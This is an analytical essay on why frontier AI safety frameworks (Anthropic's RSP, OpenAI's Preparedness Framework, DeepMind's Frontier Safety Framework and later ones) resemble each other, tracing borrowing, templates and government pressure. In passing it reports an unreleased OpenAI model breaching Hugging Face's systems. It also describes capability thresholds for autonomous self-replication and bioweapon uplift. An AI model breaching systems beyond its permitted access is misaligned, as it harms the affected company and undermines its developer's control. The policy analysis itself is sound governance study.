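# Why frontier AI safety frameworks resemble each other: shared templates, outside pressure and direct borrowing

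## Frontier safety frameworks and four reasons they may look alike

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, and which protections it will add if the tests find them. These are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out large-scale cyberattacks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had one, more than double the number at the start of the year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

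Some companies surely copied Anthropic or one another, which is how people often explain why the documents look alike. But companies can also end up with similar documents because someone outside the industry wrote the outline, or because a government gave them all the same deadline. The reason matters if a leading company loosens its policy, because the others may do the same if they are following it but probably won't if a law constrains them.

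### How a threshold works

Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. For example, under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat. A novice here means anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. OpenAI measures the help against what the same person could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not meet the threshold.

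Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must meet a set security standard, meant partly to stop thieves from taking the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone could use to run the model). It must also have working safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. The next level, Critical, covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a biological threat from start to finish without a human. At that level, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for each model, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

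OpenAI has now assigned these levels to actual models. Its *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September 2026, announced the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, in a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Companies revise their frameworks, some of them often, and any argument about who copied whom depends on the dates.

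| Document | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0: 19 September 2023 | 2.0: 15 October 2024; 2.1: 31 March 2025; 2.2: 14 May 2025; 3.0: 24 February 2026; 3.1: 2 April 2026; 3.2: 29 April 2026; 3.3: 26 May 2026; 3.4: 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta: 18 December 2023 | 2: 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | |
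| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0: May 2024 | 2.0: February 2025; 3.0: September 2025 |

Anthropic's RSP was still at version 3.4 when the company updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0 a year earlier, when METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

OpenAI has two rows because it keeps two documents. It wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets new laws, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra,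 looked as if it might reach Critical. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gave no date for the new version, and the company had apparently not published it by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still sorted tests by the categories and levels of version 2, so version 2 remains the text to compare with other companies' frameworks.

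### Four explanations

Suppose two companies both promise to check whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and to hold the model back if it could.

One company may have read the other's framework and borrowed the feature directly. When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it wrote that its goal had been to offer an example that others "might draw inspiration from" in writing their own (Anthropic, 2026).

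Or both companies may have worked from a shared template, a text by a government, non-profit or industry body from which several companies take the same content. In that case, neither company needs to have read the other's document.

Shared external pressure is a demand, deadline or law that gives several companies the same reason to act at the same time. The Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which companies promised to publish a safety framework, are an obvious candidate.

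Finally, the two companies may have reached similar answers independently. They build similar models and employ people who have read the same research. Anyone who worries about AI and biological weapons will soon want to know how much a model helps non-experts, since experts are few and can already do a good deal. Two teams could therefore both settle on a novice threshold without consulting each other.

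A template gives companies content for a safety policy, while outside pressure gives them a reason to publish one. The two are easy to confuse because the same body often provides both. If a government tells ten companies to publish a safety policy by February but doesn't specify what it should contain, the ten policies will have nearly the same date and possibly very different contents. If a non-profit posts a model policy with no deadline, few companies may adopt it, but the policies of those that do will match in detail.

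Both reasons apply to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet requirements from California and the European Union. Some of its content comes from those requirements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework lowers the threshold to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. Those figures match SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish a framework. OpenAI carried over the biological threshold from its own earlier document rather than taking it from California or the EU.

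A template can also spread one company's design to the others. Say company A publishes a framework with three danger levels. A non-profit studies it, decides that danger levels are good practice and adds them to a list of what every framework should contain. Companies B, C and D follow the list and end up using A's design without ever having looked at A's framework. To detect this kind of borrowing, one would check whether anybody had put danger levels on a list before A published. California's SB 53 may be a real example. Among other things, the law requires developers to describe their thresholds, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Legislators adopted that wording in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI had already used tiers for well over a year. A company that now adds tiers because of SB 53 may well be adopting an idea that legislators took from its competitors.

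The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell proposed a related classification in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), which describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on, especially governments. For example, a manufacturer fits pollution controls because regulations require them. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When managers can't tell what works, they copy an organisation that seems to be doing well. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members have similar training and carry the same idea of good practice from one employer to another.

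Coercive pressure corresponds fairly well to shared external pressure, and mimetic pressure to direct borrowing. Normative pressure is harder to place. It produces a template if the profession writes its ideas down, but if people only carry the ideas in their heads, their answers to the same problem look independent when they are not. This is a real concern in AI safety, a small field in which people move between companies, non-profits and government institutes. DiMaggio and Powell warned that their three types are not always distinct in practice. They also said little about organisations that converge because each has found a good solution, since they wanted to explain similarity that arises whether or not it makes organisations more effective. That explanation still has to be considered for safety frameworks, because some of their features may simply be sensible.

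### Four levels of likeness

"The frameworks are alike" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

- Existence: both companies have published a framework.
- Structure: both frameworks have the same main parts, such as thresholds, tests, safeguards and a procedure for revising the document.
- Specific provisions: both contain the same particular rule, for instance a threshold for help to novices with biological weapons.
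- Wording: both express the rule in the same words.

The biological thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* show how resemblance can weaken further down this list. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all had frameworks with capability levels that trigger safeguards, including a level for weapons that kill on a large scale. But the provisions differed, and almost no phrase appeared in all four. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and covered nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. OpenAI's level covered only chemical and biological weapons and used the 2021 baseline. Google DeepMind defined its level by the attacker's resources ("low to medium resourced actors") and by how much expected harm the model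 adds. Microsoft used a four-step scale, on which help counted as High if it went to a "medium-skilled" person with a known threat or to an expert with a novel one.

Each explanation is therefore most believable at a particular level of detail. A deadline can explain why a dozen frameworks exist, but not why two of them contain the same sentence, which somebody must have supplied. Companies working separately on the same problem could plausibly arrive at a similar structure, and perhaps a similar provision, but this becomes less likely as the shared details grow more arbitrary. A single framework may also need several explanations, since a company may have published it because of a summit, taken its structure from a non-profit and borrowed one clause from a rival.

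### Copying or a common cause

Researchers who study how customs and laws spread have long faced this difficulty. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented figures on the marriage customs of some 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute, and drew conclusions from which customs tended to occur together. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of these peoples were really independent cases. If several had got a custom from one source, Tylor was counting the same case several times. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. Policy researchers usually face the reverse problem, in which governments or companies seem to influence each other when in fact one outside cause has acted on all of them.

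An invented example shows how convincingly outside pressure can look like copying. In it, 36 companies never read each other's frameworks. In the first year, six of them (one in six) add a clause that protects whistleblowers, each for its own reasons. At the start of the second year, a regulator asks 24 of the remaining 30 to add such a clause, and 20 do. Of the six companies outside the regulator's reach, one adds it.

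No company in this example copied another, but an analyst who had the adoption dates and didn't know about the regulator could easily think they had. In the first year, with no earlier adopters to copy, 17 per cent of companies adopted the clause. In the second year, with six examples available, 21 out of 30 did, or 70 per cent. The evidence against copying comes from comparing the companies that heard from the regulator, where 20 of 24 adopted the clause, with those that did not, where 1 of 6 did. The second group could have read the same six examples as everyone else, yet it adopted the clause at the first-year rate. If four or five of those six companies had added it, copying would be a serious possibility.

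Researchers can rarely compare frontier AI companies that face outside pressure with ones that don't. Only about a dozen companies have frameworks, and most of them face the same summits, laws and journalists.

Another method is to compare the wording of the texts, as Kristin Garrett and Joshua Jansa (2015) did for US state laws in *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*. Political scientists had mostly recorded whether and when each state passed a given law, which doesn't show whether the state learned from another state or took its bill from an interest group. For two policies, limits on insurance cover for abortion and laws on self-defence, Garrett and Jansa scored how similar the states' texts were to each other and to model bills written by interest groups. They treated the scores as links in a network and examined whether early-adopting states or interest groups were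 at its centre. They concluded that a narrow focus on states learning from states hides the role of interest groups.

Anyone who compares only Anthropic's framework with OpenAI's, without a third text that both may have drawn on, will find either Anthropic's influence or nothing. But self-defence laws also show that a model bill may itself have an earlier source. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that circulates model bills among state legislators, based its model act on the law that Florida had passed in 2005. A state that used the group's text was therefore using Florida's indirectly, much as companies B, C and D were using A's danger levels.

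### Five tests

None of the following tests settles a case alone, but they fail in different ways, so it means something when several of them agree.

Dates can rule out possible sources of a shared feature, since no company can have copied a clause that did not yet exist. But they can't establish that the later company looked at the earlier one's framework. Publication dates are also a poor guide to drafting dates. A company may work on a framework for months and talk to outside advisers who are also talking to its rivals, so a gap of a few weeks between two publications is almost no evidence of who had the feature first.

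If a government or a non-profit asked for a feature before any company had it, a template or outside pressure is a strong candidate explanation, and there is less reason to think the other companies copied the first one to adopt it. This test does not show whether the companies would have adopted the feature anyway. It also misses requests that officials made in private, and it can mislead when the outsider got the idea from a company, as may have happened with the tiers in SB 53.

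Unusual wording that recurs across frameworks can suggest borrowing. In a clear case of reuse, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats almost word for word the Preparedness Framework's description of the second tier of biological risk, including the term "novice", its definition in brackets and the 2021 baseline. Anthropic's threshold doesn't match OpenAI's nearly as closely. Both mention a basic technical background, but two drafters could easily choose that phrase separately. Even a match that looks distinctive can have another explanation. Microsoft's scale runs from low through medium and high to critical, as did the scale in OpenAI's first framework, but security engineers have long graded software flaws with the same four words. Shared wording may therefore come from a common source, and without dates it doesn't show who copied whom. A lack of shared wording doesn't rule out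 borrowing either, because a company can take an idea and rewrite every sentence.

A company's own credit to a source is about the best evidence of borrowing available to outsiders. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI acknowledges in one footnote that its adoption of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP", and in another that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI credits METR's proposal of responsible scaling policies. The credits in the Preparedness Framework cover only two kinds of report and a set of criteria, not the whole framework. OpenAI also says only that its adoption of the reports "parallels" Anthropic's policy, not that it got the idea from Anthropic. A credit may be partly a courtesy, and the absence of one proves little, since companies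 have no duty to cite sources in their policies.

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 gives an unusual chance to see how rivals respond when the first mover changes its framework. If rivals had been following Anthropic all along, some of them should make similar changes, whereas rivals bound by a law or a promise should not. But a company that keeps a rule it originally copied may have come to believe in it, or may just be slow. OpenAI, for example, took sixteen months to get from its first framework to its second. Galton's problem also arises again, because a rival that does change its framework may be reacting to the same new models and competition as Anthropic rather than copying it.

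## The first three frameworks, September 2023 to May 2024

Anthropic published its framework first, so it could have been the model for the next two, but there were other possible influences. The White House had collected safety promises from the leading companies in July 2023, a non-profit was developing the design that Anthropic used, and the British government asked for safety policies in September, the same month Anthropic published its own.

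### Promises, a proposal and a request

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023) listed six practices that many of the companies had promised: testing models, reporting on them, securing their weights, taking reports of vulnerabilities, marking AI-generated material and researching AI's risks. Separately from these six, it listed responsible capability scaling, which included deciding in advance what to do if a test showed that a model was dangerous.

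ARC Evals, the non-profit that later became METR, was already working on such policies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argues that a good policy has five parts. A company should name the dangerous capabilities that would make it unsafe to keep scaling (building more capable models) with its current protections. It should also say which protections it needs, test often enough to get early warning, be ready to pause if the protections fall behind, and let outsiders verify this. In the main example, a model can walk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. If the developer can't stop users from getting that help, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't stop thieves from taking the model's weights, it must not develop further models with this ability until its security improves.

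Anthropic's policy, the first RSP, drew on a template that METR, then called ARC Evals, had not yet published. METR posted the proposal on 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. But Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing, and it thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". METR credited Christiano with much of the proposal's intellectual content.

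Anthropic also mentioned emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. METR cites a speech about responsible scaling by Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, so she was promoting the idea by 26 September at the latest. That month she asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK Government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, doesn't give the exact day of the request, which may have come before or after Anthropic's policy. The request went to seven companies and covered nine areas, according to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), a review by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk. Anthropic sent answers on all nine in a letter dated 5 October and also published them in *Our response to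 the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*. The recipients therefore probably knew by early October that capability scaling was one of the areas.

OpenAI's formal reply dates from 26 October, according to the entry *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. OpenAI also published a related post, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, which it presented as part of its contribution to the British summit. The post announced a Preparedness team under Aleksander Mądry, which would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" covering tests for dangerous capabilities, protective actions and oversight. This plan, announced five weeks after Anthropic's policy, became the Preparedness Framework.

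Google DeepMind was also working on its framework before OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework on 18 December. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which scored the companies' replies, gave DeepMind 75 per cent. It took marks off under capability scaling because DeepMind had not yet published the policy it was preparing. DeepMind released its framework on 17 May 2024. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company planned to discuss the document at a summit in Seoul the following week. The Seoul commitments came after all three frameworks, though the summit may have influenced DeepMind's choice of date.

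### How the first RSP worked

Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2, which meant the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with the risk from search engines and textbooks alone. It would also reach ASL-3 if it passed at least half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. One of the five sample tasks was to write a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, with a working AI agent inside it.

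Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would need security strong enough that hackers and terrorist groups were unlikely to steal it. Before using or releasing the model, the company would need experts to spend dozens of hours trying and failing to get it to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promised to pause if these measures weren't ready.

A model might become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic built in a safety margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power training would have needed without better methods. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and new tools. The tests were designed to detect danger while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the real threshold.

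If a model with an effective compute of 1 just fails to set off the alarm, the threshold is at 6 or above. Anthropic tests again at 4, where the alarm goes off while the model is still below the threshold by a factor of at least 1.5. If Anthropic had waited until 8, the model could have passed the threshold without anyone knowing.

### The seven practices in the UK paper

British officials broke responsible capability scaling down into seven practices. The table compares them with the first version of each company's framework.

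| Practice in the UK paper, October 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before developing or deploying a model, and keep monitoring | Yes: regular tests, and forecasts before each training run | Yes: tests before, during and after training, and monitoring of misuse | Yes: regular tests, as an aim |
| Set risk thresholds in advance | Yes: ASL-3 defined, ASL-4 to follow | Yes: four levels in each of four risk categories | Yes: seven "critical capability levels" |
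| Commit to safeguards at each threshold, then assess the remaining risk | Yes: set measures for ASL-3, and expert attacks on the protected model | Mostly: a second risk score with safeguards on, but few specific safeguards | Partly: graded lists of safeguards, not yet matched to thresholds |
| Fit safeguards to each stage of development and deployment | Yes: separate measures for holding a model and for using it | Yes: the same division | Yes: separate scales for security and deployment |
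| Prepare to pause | Yes: including plans for the company's finances | Mostly: rules for stopping, and yearly safety drills | Partly: a pause, or additional protocols instead |
| Share risk information with governments and other companies | Partly: incident reports to other labs from ASL-3, and public test results where possible | Partly: government access for testing | Not yet: "exploring" when to alert outside bodies |
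| Internal accountability and outside verification | Partly: board approval and a responsible officer, but outside audits only suggested for ASL-4 | Yes: advisory group, board oversight and independent audits | Not yet: would explore a role for third parties |

Anthropic had the first five practices in full and the other two in part more than five weeks before the UK paper came out. OpenAI and DeepMind later adopted some version of the same five. Both could have copied Anthropic. They could also have worked from the UK paper's list, or from METR's five parts, which cover much of the same material, without reading Anthropic's policy. All three texts were public by December 2023, so the dates fit any of these explanations.

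No group of companies heard from Donelan but couldn't read Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or the reverse. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft received the same request as the other three and could read the same policy. They answered the request, but none had published a full framework by May 2024, so neither Anthropic's example nor a minister's letter was enough by itself to produce one.

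The British paper probably drew in part on Anthropic's policy too. Officials wrote that they had gathered practices which some companies were "already implementing", along with ideas from academics and civil society, and some of the details are close to the RSP. Anthropic had worried about "overshooting" a threshold and added a "safety buffer", and officials advised companies to avoid "overshooting" by using "buffer thresholds". They also suggested that a company's board sign off its policy and that a named person answer for key decisions. Anthropic had already provided for both. A company that followed the paper may therefore have borrowed from Anthropic indirectly.

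The last two practices are more informative because, on them, the UK government asked for more than Anthropic had promised. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included audits of its test results by qualified, independent third parties. Anthropic had only guessed that outside audits would be needed at ASL-4, a level it had not yet defined. The UK paper and METR both called for outside checks, so if OpenAI borrowed the idea, either is a more likely source than the RSP. DeepMind received the UK request too but adopted neither practice at first, so the request did not determine what its framework contained. Officials had also told companies that they weren't mandating any particular combination.

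### Shared words and numbers

One passage in OpenAI's framework is close to Anthropic's wording. Anthropic had separated "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing a powerful model, from deployment risks, which arise from its "active use". OpenAI separated "containment measures", for risks related to possession, from deployment measures, for risks from "active use". The UK Government drew a similar distinction in October, but its chapter on capability scaling did not use the word containment for it.

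Both companies also defined a catastrophe partly as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's other measure was thousands of deaths. OpenAI at first wrote only of severe harm to "many individuals", then changed this to thousands in version 2. OpenAI's drafters had probably read Anthropic's policy closely. The wording could also have reached both companies through METR, which advised Anthropic and published a guide with sample language for such policies.

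OpenAI took at least one term from METR. The risks it listed in October 2023 included "autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA)", the name and abbreviation METR used for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Anthropic's policy covers the same danger under the names "autonomous replication" and "self-replication". Outside pressure to address this danger had come first. According to METR, several companies had already promised the White House that they would test for self-replication.

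The testing timetable in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* looks like an adjusted version of Anthropic's. DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It would design its tests to give warning before a model came within that distance of a threshold. OpenAI would test whenever effective compute more than doubled, but it set no interval in months. British officials recommended regular tests and buffers but gave no numbers.

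DeepMind and Anthropic used the same unit of measurement, three-month testing interval and sixfold buffer. Some of this overlap could be coincidence, because three months is a natural interval and any company that tests at intervals needs some margin. But with all three matching, DeepMind probably took the scheme from Anthropic or from someone who had advised both companies. If it was an adviser, METR is the obvious candidate, since DeepMind thanked it for "contributing their expertise on Responsible Capability Scaling".

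The two companies also shared a source on security. Anthropic worked out its measures with the researchers behind a forthcoming report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American think tank. DeepMind then matched its security levels to RAND's, so that its level 4, for instance, corresponds roughly to RAND's level 5. From the companies' documents alone, the resulting similarities could look like borrowing between them.

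### Three different designs

OpenAI and DeepMind did not adopt Anthropic's system of safety levels, the most recognisable part of its policy. Anthropic had modelled the levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. A laboratory that moves up a biosafety level has to adopt a whole package of precautions, and so would Anthropic if a model reached ASL-3, whether the danger came from weapons or from autonomy. Anthropic also deliberately left the higher levels undefined; it would define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and so on for each later level.

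OpenAI scored each model from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each model got two scores per category, one without safeguards and one with them. OpenAI would release a model only if its scores with safeguards were medium or below, and would develop it further only if they were high or below. The other two frameworks had no equivalent of the persuasion category.

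The second score matters if, for example, a model is capable of helping a biology student make a weapon but reliably refuses to. OpenAI could score it high without safeguards and medium with them, and release it. Anthropic would ignore the refusals when setting the level, because anyone who stole the weights could probably train them away. The model would be ASL-3, and Anthropic could release it only with the full set of ASL-3 measures.

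DeepMind identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm and asked what minimum abilities each would take, rather than giving models an overall grade or scores. This produced seven critical capability levels across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would reach one of the research levels if it could significantly speed up AI research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenAI had put automated AI research under model autonomy, and Anthropic had mentioned it only as a possible criterion for ASL-4. DeepMind also had separate scales of safeguards, with five levels for security and four for deployment, so a model could in principle need very tight security but only moderate controls on its use.

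On biology, DeepMind's framework was closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. It set one level for helping non-experts develop known threats and another for helping experts develop new ones. Five months earlier, OpenAI had combined much the same two cases in its high level, which covered helping an expert develop a novel threat or helping someone with basic training create a threat of any kind. Anthropic's first policy did not divide the risk this way, so it was not the source. DeepMind may have borrowed the division from OpenAI, whose framework it cited. It could also have reached the division independently by asking who would benefit from a model's help, since biologists were already debating how far language models would spread expertise.

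### Who influenced whom

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its RSP "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took almost exactly three months, which fits that account. DeepMind took nearly eight, although it was already preparing a policy in October 2023. But both companies first publicly indicated that they had a plan when they responded to the British request, so the timing supports Donelan's influence about as well as Anthropic's.

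Anthropic had a reason to make the claim when it announced version 3.0, because it was giving up some of its earlier commitments and the claim helped to show that the old policy had done some good. But the company had already said in 2023, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, part of its answer to the UK, that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies and that this had motivated it to publish the RSP. In the same answer, it welcomed the British government's advocacy of the idea.

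The British government claimed credit as well. Donelan told Parliament in November 2023, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), that "we secured the publication of the main AI companies' safety policies". She added that she had been advocating responsible capability scaling, which she compared to a smoke alarm. As the minister responsible for the summit, she had as much to gain from her account as Anthropic had from its own. She did secure the replies of October 2023, which the companies published at her request, but it is less clear that she secured the frameworks that followed.

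OpenAI said little to support either account. In December 2023 it described the Preparedness Framework as one more way of meeting its July commitments to the White House. It also recognised "other organizations" for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies". Anthropic was the only leading developer that had published one, but OpenAI linked the phrase to METR's proposal and did not name Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, Mądry had told a US Senate forum that much of the company's understanding came from iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023). When the framework came out, he presented it as a matter of science in an interview with Axios (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023).

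OpenAI later tied the same document to other promises. On the day of the Seoul commitments in May 2024, it said they matched "steps we have already taken". In February 2025, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* presented the framework as progress on what OpenAI had promised at Bletchley and Seoul. The framework predates Seoul, so that summit can't have caused it. Companies evidently fit their account of a policy's origins to the occasion, so OpenAI's silence about Anthropic in 2023 proves little.

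DeepMind was more open about its sources. It wrote that its framework was "informed by the broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling", and a footnote cited the UK paper, METR's proposal, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework, in that order. It used the British government's name for the approach rather than Anthropic's or METR's. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) said that the framework also built on its own research into testing models for critical capabilities. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision, version 3.0, still linked to the UK paper, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's policy was therefore one of several acknowledged influences on DeepMind's framework.

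Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, made a stronger claim than Anthropic's own. "Many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's RSP", they wrote in a 2026 blog post, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They had less at stake than Anthropic, but they gave no examples and made the remark in passing, while warning that other companies might now weaken their commitments. They counted eleven companies that had adopted frameworks after Anthropic, so many of these could have used Anthropic's as a model even if the first two did not.

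To say that DeepMind and OpenAI modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's RSP is too strong. DeepMind took a good deal from the RSP, probably including its timetable for tests, but designed its own thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI seems to have borrowed less, perhaps a distinction and a definition, and its borrowing is harder to establish. If the three frameworks had a common model, it was more likely METR's proposal than Anthropic's policy. Anthropic and DeepMind both thanked METR for its help, OpenAI linked to METR's proposal, and most of what all three frameworks share is what METR had asked for.

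## The Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the frameworks that followed

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the day the AI Seoul Summit opened and four days after Google DeepMind released its framework. Sixteen companies each promised to have a published framework by the next summit, which began in Paris on 10 February 2025. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

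### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments, which has an introduction and eight numbered paragraphs. In the introduction, companies promise to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks". The numbered paragraphs describe what a company should do about those risks and therefore what its framework should cover.

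Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close its models are to them. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, explain how it chose the thresholds, and give examples of situations it would consider intolerable.

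Under Paragraph III, the company agrees to explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights. Paragraph IV covers models that reach a threshold anyway. The company may continue only if it judges that the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve this, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

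Suppose a company decides it would be intolerable for its model to help untrained people make a dangerous virus, and tests show that the model can. The company may still release it if refusals and filters bring the risk back under the threshold. If they don't, it has promised to stop. But the company itself picks the threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards.

The other four paragraphs are looser. Companies agree to take account of emerging best practice and keep investing in their ability to do all this (V), and to assign people and resources to it (VI). They agree to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or give away too much commercially sensitive information (VII). They also agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models and their framework (VIII), which a company could satisfy by explaining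 that no outsiders are involved.

Two omissions matter for comparing the frameworks. The text mentions no particular danger, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. It also doesn't require capability thresholds, so companies could define their thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

The commitments were voluntary. They set no penalty for missing the deadline, and the main consequence of failure was bad publicity. They also created no body to read the frameworks or rule on whether a company had kept its word. Amazon, for example, describes its framework as consistent with the commitments and promises not to deploy a model above a threshold without appropriate safeguards. It doesn't promise to stop developing one, although paragraph IV of the commitments covers both development and deployment.

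A company could also meet the deadline with a fairly thin document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with about a third of the available marks, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Companies and governments have continued to rely on voluntary promises since. In September 2026, six of the Seoul signatories made a new one at the White House, centred on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

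### Who published, and when

Magic, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, bringing the number of signatories to twenty (MLex, 2025). Three had frameworks before Seoul, and nine more had published one by December 2025, according to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR listed two other signatories separately from these twelve: IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published no comparable document: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

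At least two of those six still had no framework in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit grades nine leading companies on evidence up to 3 June, found none from Mistral or Z.ai. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) had recorded Z.ai's framework as published, but METR listed none a month later, and the institute's 2026 finding suggests the earlier entry was a mistake.

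| Company and framework | First published | Signed the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy | Summer 2024 | February 2025 |
| Naver, AI Safety Framework | Summer 2024 | May 2024 |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | May 2024 |
| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | May 2024 |
| Cohere, Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | May 2024 |
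| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | May 2024 |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 February 2025 | May 2024 |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | 10 February 2025 (draft) | May 2024 |
| Nvidia, Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 2025 | February 2025 |

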